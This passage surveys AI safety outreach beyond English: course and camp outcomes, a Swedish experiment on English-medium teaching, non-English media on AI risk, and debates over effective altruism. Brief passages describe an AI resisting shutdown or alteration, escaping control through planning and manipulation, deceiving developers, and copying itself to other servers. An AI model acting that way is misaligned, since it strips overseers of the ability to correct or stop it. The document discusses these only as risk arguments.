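| Hackathon, Mexico | Not stated; at least one project title in Spanish | 65 | About $35 each | 19 projects, one of which continued in a fellowship |
| ENAIS course, online | Spanish | Not published | Not published | Not published |

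Reading groups in Japanese and Chinese don't seem to have published comparable numbers.

Question-and-answer sites avoid some of the difficulties of running a course because readers can look up one point at a time without joining a group. Stampy's AI Safety Info, which the YouTube educator Rob Miles started, had 280 answers at launch and aimed to serve everyone from beginners to future researchers. It doesn't seem to have an edited version in another language, though short answers should be fairly easy to machine-translate.

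Students wrote *Español AI Safety guide for true beginners by true begginers* after feeling overwhelmed by the subject. They explain it in Spanish but keep English terms such as "Safety Layer" and "output", which gives readers some of the vocabulary they will need later. The guide describes the Safety Layer as a last check on an answer before the user sees it. That describes a filter fairly well, but a reader might not realize that developers also try to make the model itself safer through training. An experienced Spanish-speaking editor could add a sentence about this.

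### Good ratings and new careers

People can enjoy a course without acting on it afterwards, and ratings alone can mislead organizers about whether a course is getting worse. AIS Collab Germany's average recommendation score fell from about 7.8 to 7 out of 10 between its winter 2023 and summer 2024 rounds, while the share of active participants who finished rose from 48% to 63%.

Neither score means much, since only 18 people answered the first survey and eight the second. According to the report, about a quarter of the summer participants wouldn't have taken part in AI safety programs otherwise, which is two of the eight who answered. Even if those eight had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 59%.

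Gelves (2026), in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, reports an average score of 9.3 out of 10, and that 14 of the 16 people who answered the survey were trying to move into AI safety work. Gelves advises treating this with caution. People are full of plans at the end of a good weekend, and asking again a year later would be much more informative.

The course in Yucatán behind *AI Safety Mexico a pilot survey in Yucatan* had a firmer result, a local study with a research center and a university. Participants met weekly to study BlueDot's material and a large survey of AI researchers, then adapted questions from that survey for the local study. Checking the translation of the questions also gave them practice in moving between the two languages.

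Jobs are the clearest outcome, but it can be hard to tell whether a course led to them. The five people BAISH counts in full-time roles include its own directors. BAISH also reports 20 members in fellowships and training but lists 25 places, presumably because some people attended more than one program. Eight of those places were at ML4Good camps, which are also introductory. These members went on to further programs, which is a good sign, but most hadn't yet found work in the field.

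Groups that keep meeting are another useful outcome. The first ML4Good camp led to a group in Lausanne, which then organized its own camp. But when Dana and colleagues set up four study groups of five students, most of whom had been to a camp, the remote ones soon stopped meeting. Weekly in-person gatherings in Paris grew from a couple of people to about 15, so friends who speak the same language still need someone to arrange for them to meet in person.

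### Who would have come anyway?

A selective camp can look effective even if it changes nobody's plans. Suppose 140 people apply for 20 places, and 30 of them would enter AI safety without any help. If interviewers give ten of the places to people from that 30, the camp can truthfully report that ten participants entered the field.

Carolina Oliveira, who then worked at ML4Good, told Gaspar in an interview that each camp received 130 to 150 applications, interviewed around 40 people and took about 20. Applicants' motivation and plans mattered most. The organization had added 15-minute interviews partly because applicants could use LLMs to fake enthusiasm in writing. If the interviews are in English, though, they favor people who can sound enthusiastic in English.

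Dana and colleagues estimated that their two camps added the equivalent of 7.4 full-time workers to the field, although 16 participants were highly involved. The estimate is lower because it adjusts for part-time work and tries to account for people who would have entered the field anyway. Both numbers depend on the organizers' judgment.

A lottery would provide better evidence. ML4Good could admit the ten strongest interviewees to each camp as usual, fill the other ten places at random from the next 20, and ask everyone a year later what they were doing. At 12 camps a year, the number Oliveira gave, the lottery would admit 120 people and turn away 120, enough to detect a large effect. The camps cost about €30,000 each, or €1,500 a person, so funders have good reason to want to know whether they bring people into the field.

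Selection also makes it difficult to compare courses in different languages. BAISH asks its students for good English, so we can't tell from their success how people without it would do. A camp in English can also recruit from many countries. Dana and colleagues were impressed by the international applicants for their later camps, and *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* is by an Indian professional living in Germany who found the camp in France on a job board. With more applicants to choose from, a camp in English could produce more researchers than one in French even if each participant learned less.

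### English now or English later?

Teaching in English can be kinder to students, because the papers and most of the jobs are in English. A student who spends two months discussing AI safety in Spanish may discover only afterwards that she can't follow a research meeting in English. A warning at the start would have saved her time, and a course in English would have given her two months of practice.

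One argument for courses in local languages is that newcomers shouldn't have to learn a hard subject and improve their English at the same time. The intensive version of BlueDot Impact's technical course takes five hours a day for six days, which leaves slower readers little time to catch up.

In *English-medium instruction and impact on academic performance*, Bälter, Kann and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to a Swedish or an English version of the same free-standing online programming course and analyzed results for 2,263 of them. In the English version, 71% attempted none of the questions in the end-of-module tests, compared with 57% in the Swedish version. Participants correctly answered an average of 4.18 of the 42 questions in English and 7.24 in Swedish.

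Most of that gap came from people leaving. The average for everyone equals the share who attempted a test multiplied by the average score of those who did:

- Swedish: 42.8% × 16.9 = 7.2
- English: 29.2% × 14.3 = 4.2

Students in the Swedish version were about 46% more likely to attempt a test. Among students who attempted one, those in the Swedish version answered only 18% more questions correctly.

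Bälter and colleagues let students switch versions and excluded the 212 who did. This could have biased the comparison, but it can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 131 students who switched from the Swedish version would have dropped out of it, and all 81 who switched from the English version would have stayed in it, drop-out would still have been 66% in English and 62% in Swedish.

More surprisingly, people who rated their Swedish and English as equally good also did worse in the English version. They may have overestimated their English, or reading in it may have been just tiring enough to make them give up. All participants had rated their reading at B1 or better in both languages. The course had no live teaching, so nobody could explain unfamiliar words.

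Studies of ordinary university courses are less worrying. *Effectiveness of EMI in higher education* (2025), which combined 28 studies of English-medium instruction (EMI), found that students taught in English learned about as much of their subject as other students, and their English improved more. But the studies that hadn't made sure the two groups were comparable tended to overstate how well teaching in English worked. *Learning in English* (Heisterkamp, Schüppert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies from nine European countries where people speak English well. Students had trouble understanding some of the teaching, but there was no clear effect on what they learned. Most of these studies had no comparison group.

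The Swedish experiment is probably the better guide to introductory AI safety courses, because people can leave these courses without penalty, whereas university students who drop a course may lose credits. AIS Collab Germany's weekly attendance fell from about 90% to 40% during its first round, so even a modest effect of language on drop-out could matter. But a good discussion leader can help someone who is struggling, which the Swedish course couldn't do.

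The kind of material matters too. Bälter and colleagues cite an Austrian study in which engineering students solved physics problems about equally well in German and English, and a French study in which law and engineering students learned less from a text in English. This suggests that English is safer for programming exercises than for a first discussion of whether a model might deceive its developers.

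A course in the local language can be worthwhile even if some of its students never manage to continue in English. Suppose 100 people started a Spanish version of a course and another 100 started an English version. At the Swedish experiment's retention rates, about 43 would remain in the Spanish version and 29 in the English one. If all 29 could continue in English, the Spanish version would still produce more people who could do so if they included more than 29 of its 43 students, or about two-thirds. The real threshold would be lower, because a Spanish course should also attract people who would never have signed up for the English one.

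A course that mixes Spanish and English could get most of the benefits of teaching in either language. The group might discuss the first weeks' ideas in Spanish, learn the English terms as they came up, and read short English papers by the end. BAISH already offers a possible next step, a workshop where participants discuss recent papers and program the methods themselves. BAISH asks for good English there too, but that is a more reasonable request of someone who has spent two months on the subject. Participants could also find out whether the subject interests them before spending a year improving their English.

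## Who discusses AI risk in other languages?

People who never take a course can follow the debate about AI risk in their own language through blogs, videos, podcasts and chat groups. The creators of these outlets include a French mathematician, a German novelist and the editors of Chinese technology news accounts with millions of followers. Most evidence about them comes from profiles and event pages, which seldom show how many followers work on AI. Chinese media are better documented, because one researcher has studied how they covered four Western essays on advanced AI.

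### A partial map

Several outlets rely heavily on English material. In October 2025 acTVism, a German media outlet, republished an American interview with Nate Soares as *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), with a German transcript, *Forscher warnt: „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten“* (2025). On the French version of his blog, the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) announced LoiZéro, a nonprofit for safety research known in English as LawZero.

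Russian speakers have been translating texts on AI risk for over a decade. In April 2014 the LessWrong user listic (2014) announced in *Russian native speakers wanted as editors (translating "Smarter Than Us")* that volunteers had translated a short book by Stuart Armstrong into Russian, and asked for help editing it. The EA Forum's *Russian-speaking EA community* now directs people from Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and other countries to a Telegram channel and a Discord server. In Moscow, Monoid AI Safety Hub expected 100 to 150 people on a Russian-language course in 2026, according to its *Announcement technical AI safety evals course*. LessWrong.ru, a Russian LessWrong site, has a page that collects posts automatically, *Сборщик RSS-лент*, which in September 2025 was still reproducing the English forum's articles untranslated.

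The audience figures below come from biographies and outside researchers, so they are approximate.

| Language | Outlet | Run by | Audience | Known activity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Science4All, YouTube channel | Lê Nguyên Hoang | 240,000 subscribers (undated) | From 2012 | Original |
| French | Monsieur Phi, YouTube channel | Thibaut Giraud | Not established | Not established | Original |
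| French | Personal blog | Yoshua Bengio | Not published | June 2025 | French version of an English blog |
| German | KI-Risiken.de, a blog, and a YouTube channel | Karl von Wendt | Not published | 2024 to 2026 | Original |
| German | Video and transcript | acTVism | Not published | October 2025 | Translated |
| Spanish | Altruismo Eficaz, online library | Tlön | Not published | From March 2025 | Translated |
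| Spanish | AI safety newsletter | An independent writer | Not published | 2026 | Original |
| Russian | LessWrong.ru, website | Not stated | Not published | September 2025 | Includes untranslated English posts |
| Chinese | AI Era and Synced, WeChat accounts | Technology news editors | Millions of followers each (May 2026) | 2026 | Includes summaries of English essays |
| Chinese | Zhihu, question-and-answer site | Its users | Nearly 280,000 views of threads on one essay (May 2026) | 2026 | Original discussion |
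| Portuguese, Japanese | Not covered here | | | | |

The Spanish entries are probably incomplete. The table also leaves out the local chapters of PauseAI, a campaign group. The directory *In-person AI safety communities* rated the group "very active" in March 2026.

### A French mathematician on YouTube

Lê Nguyên Hoang has written articles and made videos about mathematics and science since 2012. In his short biography of himself, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, he lists English and French versions of his Science4All channel and says the French one is more popular. He also ran Robustly Beneficial, a podcast on AI safety.

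Hoang's French channel had over 165,000 subscribers in 2020, according to AMLD, a machine-learning conference where he spoke. Le Futurologue, a French podcast that later interviewed him, put it at 240,000 subscribers and 19 million views. The channel covers science in general, so only some subscribers are an audience for AI risk. But if one in a thousand does machine-learning research, Hoang reaches 240 researchers, which would be a lot for any AI safety group in France.

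Hoang is concerned with the recommendation algorithms that already choose what people watch, whereas most English-language forum writers tend to worry about future systems. A recommender scores possible videos and shows the viewer the highest-scoring ones, so much depends on what its designers tell it to maximize. According to Waag's *Science4All*, a Dutch guide to his videos, Hoang's central point is that designers chose engagement over truth or well-being, and that the harms that followed were predictable.

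Hoang has also made this argument in English. He wrote on the EA Forum that people who can't see how a recommender could pose an existential threat are reasoning like people who can't see how human-level AI could. He also repeated Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that the greatest danger of AI is people deciding too early that they understand it. YouTube receives 500 hours of new video every minute, so nobody can review everything its algorithm learns from.

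The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a risk because they can't imagine it. It doesn't show that a recommender could cause human extinction, and a reader could accept that YouTube's algorithm is poorly understood and does real damage without considering it as dangerous as a machine that resists shutdown. Still, Hoang's viewers can check what he says about YouTube against their own experience, which they can't do with a scenario about superintelligence.

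In his case the overlap with local research is clear, because he is a researcher himself. He worked on the security of AI algorithms at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and became an assistant professor at Télécom Paris in 2026. He also co-founded Tournesol, a research project that invites the public to help build more democratic recommendation algorithms.

Other French outlets invite researchers as guests. For the first episode of Nantes Université's *Allô la Science*, young people questioned Adrien Denèle, a journalist and streamer who had created an exhibition about runaway AI. A computer scientist and a specialist in cybersecurity law were also there to answer questions.

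### A German novelist and his critics

Karl von Wendt wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several startups, and now publishes science fiction as Karl Olsberg. He runs the blog KI-Risiken.de ("AI risks") and makes videos in German. In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), an interview for a German journal of technology assessment, Heil and von Wendt discussed whether AI could escape human control.

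Von Wendt took his main argument from economics. Getting a contractor to build a house exactly as the client wants is hard for three reasons. The client has to explain precisely what they want, the contractor may want to do as little as possible for the agreed price, and the client has to judge the result even though some defects appear only years later. Von Wendt thinks all three problems are worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand each other and can't take it to court.

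The second problem needs more explanation, since an AI has no profit to protect. Von Wendt explained it with instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off or altered. He called Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer deliberately exaggerated. He also offered German readers a comparison with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who can start a spell but not stop it, and a German name for the alignment problem, *Zielangleichungsproblem* ("goal adjustment problem"), which he considered clumsy.

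He wanted developers to stop work on general AI for now and build specialized systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But when asked whether only general AI could escape control, he said that a system might do so with just two abilities, long-term planning and superhuman manipulation, even if it couldn't fry an egg. A fairly narrow system could therefore be dangerous too, so his proposal needs to distinguish safe abilities from dangerous ones, not just specialized systems from general ones.

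His interviewer, Reinhard Heil, objected to the claim that Germans hardly take AI risk seriously. He pointed out that the German Ethics Council, technology assessment researchers and campaign groups had all studied AI risks in depth. Von Wendt answered that he had meant existential risks, and Heil agreed that these received less attention. The disagreement again came from the two definitions of AI safety. Under the broad definition, Germany already had a lively discussion in German, and von Wendt was adding existential risk to it.

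Some researchers in Germany have engaged critically with AI risk. ITAS, a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, runs a project on uncontrollable AI. Its *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* lists an interview alongside a 2025 conference talk that questioned the assumptions and rhetoric behind stories of existential risk.

Von Wendt has become a regular on LessWrong. His profile describes him as a German writer and links to his German work, but he posts in English. One post begins with an epistemic status note. Another is a story about an AI takeover, which he and his collaborators extended after a comment from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*. In 2026, von Wendt responded to Anthropic's claim that it couldn't pause AI development on its own.

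### Western essays in Chinese

The largest known audience for AI risk outside English is in China. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI analyzed 61 mainland Chinese sources about four essays:

| Essay | Chinese sources | Likely total readership | Share mentioning US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
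| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |

The readership estimates seem to rest on view counts, so one person who opened five articles may be counted five times. The fellow found that 85% of the sources took no position on the essay and described this as "serious, sympathetic engagement". "Serious" seems fair, but a neutral summary doesn't show sympathy, and people who found the essays silly may not have bothered to write about them.

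Chinese editors often cut the essays' passages about China. All four essays discuss competition between the United States and China, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. A financial news site published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay, including his fear of losing control of AI, but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's version referred to "large state entities" instead of the Party.

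The fellow thinks editors probably made these cuts themselves, partly to avoid trouble and partly because their readers prefer technology to geopolitics. This is plausible because the original essays seem to be freely available in China and some writers discussed the passages about China.

Editors can also change an imported argument by adding to it. When Le Grand Continent, a French magazine, presented an interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, it added critical commentary. Yampolskiy had called for cooperation with China on safety, and the magazine pointed out that this might mean accepting the Party's control over its people. Unlike the Chinese reader, who can't tell that anything is missing, the French reader gets the argument along with a reason to doubt it.

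*2025年的人工智能*, on a Chinese document site, is a line-by-line translation of an English essay by technicalities (2025) on the past year in AI. The translator kept the opening note on the author's confidence and rendered the forum term "epistemic status" as *renzhi zhuangtai*, roughly "cognitive state", which a Chinese newcomer might misread as a comment on the author's mental health.

### A bridge or a public of its own

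A community that discusses AI risk in another language can introduce people to the subject and direct them to English-language courses, forums and employers. It can also hold its own debates, to which local researchers and officials respond, whether or not its members read LessWrong.

Audience size doesn't show whether a group is a bridge to English-language work, a public that discusses AI risk in its own language, or just an audience. Suppose two chat groups each have 1,000 regular members. Over a year, 100 members of the first start posting on English forums or apply to English-language programs, and nearly all the group's links lead to English pages. This group is mainly a bridge. Only five members of the second do the same, but half the group's links lead to work in its own language, and a ministry asks two members for advice, so it is mainly a public. A third group might show neither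 result and would be just an audience.

By this test, the Russian LessWrong page is purely a bridge, and because it reproduces posts in English, only people who read English can use it. Von Wendt's work and Hoang's have features of both a bridge and a separate public. The Chinese discussion looks most like a separate public, though it gets much of its material from abroad.

Translations don't always bring new people into the community. On *Tapatakt's Shortform*, a LessWrong page where a Russian translator posts short notes, someone who had translated Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning into Slovak said the result was "nothing". People shared the translation on social networks, but the few Slovaks who came to a meetup had all found the community online without reading it. The Slovak translator concluded that very smart people usually know they should learn English.

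This is fair evidence that the translation brought few people to meetups, but it doesn't show what happened to readers who enjoyed the essays and didn't attend. Another participant suggested that even people who read English fluently may prefer their own language in their free time, which may be when they are most open to a new subject.

### Why arguments rarely come back

Ideas can spread mostly from English into other languages even if nobody wants that. Suppose 500 people read a good argument on a French site, and five of them also post on English forums. If each of the five has a 5% chance of writing it up in English, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If 200 people who write in French read an English essay, and each has the same 5% chance of passing it on in French, at least one almost certainly will.

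*L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime*, a post on the French free software site LinuxFr, makes the kind of argument that might not reach English readers. It questions the idea of a single superintelligence that runs everything. Such a system would have to survive a natural disaster that destroyed much of its computing power. If it keeps duplicates of itself, it is no longer single, and the copies have to cooperate or compete. If it instead has far more computing power than it needs, it has to restrain itself somehow and may lose control of its own infrastructure. The post also raises the question of what would follow if the system kept backups of itself, and recommends a video by Monsieur Phi about backups for humans.

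A LessWrong reader might reply that copies with the same goal would have little to fight about. That exchange would be useful, but the two sides would first need to be in contact.

The imbalance is easiest to see with China. In April 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), an issue of an English newsletter from a Beijing organization, advertised "over 1,000 subscribers". A single American essay probably had a thousand times as many readers in Chinese. The comparison is rough, because a subscriber may read every issue while a view may last ten seconds, and the newsletter may have had many more than 1,000 subscribers. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully. *China x AI reference list August 2025 update* (2025), an English reading list, assumes that most of its audience cannot read Chinese easily.

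As a result, English readers may misjudge what people elsewhere already know. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* warned that international understanding of Chinese views "remains limited". The fellow who studied the Chinese articles suggests that Western participants in talks with China can skip the basic explanations, at least with people who follow technology.

### The people who carry ideas back

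When an idea reaches English readers, it is often because its author presented it in English. Hoang made his case about recommenders to effective altruists in English, and von Wendt makes his own case in English on LessWrong. Ideas from ITAS also reach English readers through academic conferences, but forum readers are unlikely to come across them there.

Discussions of AI risk in other languages can take years to reach English readers. In 2018, a representative of Russia's effective altruism society interviewed Ash Vardanian, a software developer, about AI safety at a LessWrong meetup in St. Petersburg. Someone posted the recording on VKontakte, a Russian social network. Vardanian later published an English machine translation in *Building AI Safely*, with notes on how the ideas had aged through 2025. The seven-year gap made the predictions more interesting to check, but too old to help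 people decide what to work on.

Organizations can do this work faster. Concordia AI summarizes Chinese policy and research for English readers, and two of its staff explained its findings on Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an American podcast. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was still active in July 2026, when it released that year's edition of its report on the country. Concordia AI also tests AI models itself, and in May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. These tests give English-speaking researchers new findings from Beijing that they can use, as well as news about China.

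English readers still depend on which texts are selected for translation. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI into English, let its readers vote on what to translate next. They chose a report by a state research academy over an article titled "The People who Resist AI", which the newsletter's author had hoped they would pick. English readers therefore learned more about official thinking than about ordinary people's objections.

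Machine translation lets many more people join discussions of AI risk, but it can also start arguments over claims that aren't in the original text. Tapatakt criticized an AI developer's announcement of a two-week pause in some of its training, then compared the Russian version with the English. The Russian suggested that the pause was just beginning, while the English referred to two weeks that had already passed. Tapatakt corrected the post and guessed that the statement had been machine-translated and not edited.

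While translating the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into Russian, Tapatakt repeatedly had to break up long sentences, and suspected that much English writing on AI safety had the same fault. As an example, Tapatakt posted one of the supplement's sentences, about studying an immature AI, rewritten as six short English sentences. A reader replied with an even shorter version.

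## Do effective altruism and longtermism attract or repel researchers elsewhere?

Effective altruism has attracted some researchers by giving them money and a community for a subject that most computer science departments ignored, and it has put off others who dislike its use of calculation in ethics or its billionaire donors. No one seems to have interviewed researchers outside the field's hubs about why they joined AI safety or stayed away, so the evidence comes from public statements, a study of insiders in Britain and California, and surveys of people who already belong to the movement or publish on AI.

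### The risk, the reason and the movement

A researcher can believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe without accepting the longtermist reason for caring about it, and can accept both without wanting to be involved with effective altruism, its donors or the way people talk on its forums. Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has signed several warnings about extreme risks from AI, but he doesn't seem to have endorsed longtermism or effective altruism. Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who died in 1993, before the effective altruism movement existed, argued that we have a duty to keep humanity in existence.

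People inside the movement disagree in similar ways. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, note that Peter Singer, one of the movement's main inspirations, had reservations in 2015 about putting existential risks ahead of poverty. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky agreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence but declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, because he doubted MIRI could do much about it. William MacAskill has said that longtermism is compatible with any factual view about how best to improve the long-run future, so a longtermist could consider AI harmless and work on pandemics.

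These distinctions matter to newcomers. A student in Nairobi who hears about all three from the same speaker may dismiss the risk because she distrusts the donors.

### Chinese scientists and the International Dialogues

Chinese computer scientists provide the best evidence that concern about catastrophic AI can exist without effective altruism. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Scientists from China and the West meet for a few days and sign a joint statement. Summaries from IDAIS and Tsinghua give these subjects:

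| Meeting | Date | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing | 2024 | Red lines for AI development, and international cooperation |
| Venice | 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Misaligned AI, and international cooperation |
| London | 2026 | Loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems |

According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice statement warned that rapid progress was bringing closer a world in which AI surpasses human intelligence. A scientist can sign such a warning without having any opinion on longtermism.

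The dialogues do have some ties to the English-speaking safety field. The Safe AI Forum organizes them, and FAR.AI, a safety research organization in Berkeley, publishes a list of signatories, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Scott Singer and colleagues trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. They say the subject gained legitimacy as a policy priority after senior Chinese figures took part in Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and signed an American nonprofit's statement on extinction risk. It seems that some Chinese scientists were already worried, and that foreign events later made it easier for officials to take them seriously.

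The signatories also don't speak for Chinese researchers in general. A professor from China interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, didn't think AI could rapidly improve itself, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Several participants with European perspectives, particularly from Germany and Britain, described similar skepticism, and a doctoral student contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". The interviewers call their international comparisons speculative because they had so little data. Someone can also doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself and still worry about losing control of it.

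Chinese researchers can also encounter AI safety through official events. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Concordia hosted a forum on safety and governance and Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Li's call there for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". MIRI wants governments to cooperate on AI, so it has a reason to collect encouraging quotations, and a premier's speech isn't evidence of what researchers think. But a doctoral student in Shanghai who hears the speech can see that the subject is respectable without any exposure to effective altruism or longtermism.

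Researchers elsewhere in Asia may find a similar route. At a 2025 conference of science organizations from countries in China's Belt and Road program, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched AIR Net (2025), a research network on AI development and governance.

### What the movement offers

Taillandier and colleagues combined three studies of effective altruism, on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. The AI study drew on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021, all in the Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism (which seeks to change the human condition through technology). They later added 15 interviews on AI safety. These interviews are good evidence of why people in the hubs joined, but not of why people elsewhere didn't.

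Some joined for moral reasons. One computer science student had rejected the movement's arguments about AI because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, which asks, among other things, how much the welfare of possible future people matters. A computer science professor said that he might work on AI safety if he were "a better person", but that doing so would lose him his funding and he couldn't support as many students.

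Money from the movement makes the professor's choice easier. Between 2016 and 2023, Open Philanthropy directed over $270 million to safety-focused AI research. Researchers can accept such money without liking its source. A scientist in the cultured meat study was "very uncomfortable" with the movement's dogmatism but thought its money had done good.

Effective altruism appealed to donors too. In MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), David Callahan, who edits a publication about philanthropy, called it an "off-the-shelf methodology" for funders who want to use data and have an impact. The movement offered charity ratings, career advice and a forum. A student arriving from a country without any AI safety researchers gets much the same support, including mentors through fellowships such as MATS.

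Effective altruism's attitude to credentials probably attracts some people and repels others. By 2016 Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise on risks from advanced AI, and had come to respect the thinking of Nick Bostrom and MIRI's staff. One interviewee said that the leading advocates of the movement's various causes were all "self-taught". This is encouraging to a clever 20-year-old in Manila without a degree from a famous university, but a professor in Seoul who has spent 30 years on AI may feel insulted, as several cultured meat scientists and entrepreneurs did when effective altruists judged their field.

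### Counting people who don't exist yet

A simple example shows why longtermist arithmetic puts many people off. Suppose $1 million could either buy malaria nets that save 200 lives or fund AI safety research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the research saves eight lives on average, far fewer than the nets. But if the future could hold 10¹⁵ people, the research saves a million lives on average. The nets would then save more lives only if the research lowered the risk by less than about one in five trillion, a change too small for anyone to measure.

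Someone in a country with malaria has good reason to object to longtermism, because her neighbors would go without bed nets based on a guess. Some members of the movement share this worry. One interviewee who gave to malaria charities told Taillandier and colleagues that the expected values in longtermist calculations were "kind of like magic numbers". A researcher at Bostrom's institute said that "astronomical" amounts of future welfare had made malaria and deworming look less important, and hoped that this wasn't "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

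But rejecting the calculation doesn't justify ignoring AI. If the same $1 million lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 people alive today on average, 40 times as many as the nets. Counting future generations changes the conclusion only when the research reduces the risk by a tiny amount, or when the danger is so distant that it mainly threatens people not yet born. People who expect dangerous AI within their lifetimes can leave future generations out of the argument.

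### Gebru's critique and the replies

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made one of the best-known attacks on effective altruism in the WIRED article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). Gebru was born in Ethiopia but had spent two decades in Silicon Valley, so she was criticizing a world she knew well. The article came out the month that FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt. Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's largest donors.

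Gebru argued that research follows funding, and that a few billionaires had steered AI research towards an imagined apocalypse while real systems harmed marginalized people. For example, FTX's charity was sponsoring an AI safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop advertised $100,000 in best-paper prizes, more than she had seen in any academic discipline. She also argued that safety money had made AI more dangerous, because OpenAI had set out to build AI that benefits humanity but started a race to build larger language models when it released GPT-3.

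Her point about priorities holds up fairly well. Campos and Schiff also found that philanthropy on extreme AI risks was unusually focused on technical problems rather than social ones. They identified a tension between funding safety and helping advance highly capable AI through leading laboratories, which supports part of her second argument. But companies also had commercial reasons to build larger models. She also counted donors rather loosely. Her evidence about Peter Thiel and Elon Musk included their talks at the movement's conferences, though Musk had also called longtermism a "close match for my philosophy".

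As an alternative, Gebru pointed to Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization in New Zealand that builds language technology. Its data license follows the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and is meant to ensure that Māori benefit first from their own data. This approach might well appeal to a researcher who has watched foreign companies collect data in her language, but a career guide about preventing extinction would give her little reason to think she belonged in AI safety.

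Someone reposted Gebru's article on the EA Forum and suggested keeping a database of "misinformation" about the movement. The post ended up with a negative score. One reader opposed the database partly because they saw effective altruism as "in some ways essentially an elite movement", whose intended audience of smart people wouldn't fall for "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces". Another thought Gebru was wrong to say that financial interests had captured the movement, but believed the best way to prove it was to work on the problems she raised, such as the carbon footprint of AI and the exploitation of data labelers. These three people don't represent the movement, but a newcomer who agreed with half of Gebru's article would probably feel unwelcome after reading the first reply and welcome after the second.

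Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later grouped effective altruism and longtermism with several older movements, including transhumanism, under the acronym TESCREAL. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they discussed how often the same people appear in these circles. Bostrom's institute, for instance, shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years. This history is useful, but people who share an office don't necessarily share every belief, and the acronym makes it harder to notice people like Peter Singer, who accept one part and doubt another.

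### "AI safety on whose terms?"

Seth Lazar, a philosopher in Australia, and Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made a milder criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They took the dangers of advanced AI seriously but argued that the prevailing technical agenda couldn't answer the critical questions. They said only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could truly limit the dangers. Who set the agenda mattered in practice because Britain was then putting £100 million into a new taskforce on AI models.

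"Only" is too strong if it suggests that engineering is secondary. Keeping a model from copying itself to another server takes engineering. But better code won't settle who may order a shutdown or who can hold the company to it, so somebody also has to decide that.

Some critics wanted to keep the term "AI safety" narrow. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, called it "totally absurd" to put human extinction in the same category as the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures. He is right that these are different problems, but his view is weak evidence of what safety researchers think, because he is an investor and a critic of content moderation.

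Other people looked for common ground. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between the two groups but finds that they want many of the same outcomes, and proposes research combining their methods. Lazar helped organize a workshop at Stanford, and the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society's report on it observed that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups. The workshop left open exactly what role these groups should have. Under the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor, a researcher could enter the field because of present harms without first agreeing that extinction matters more.

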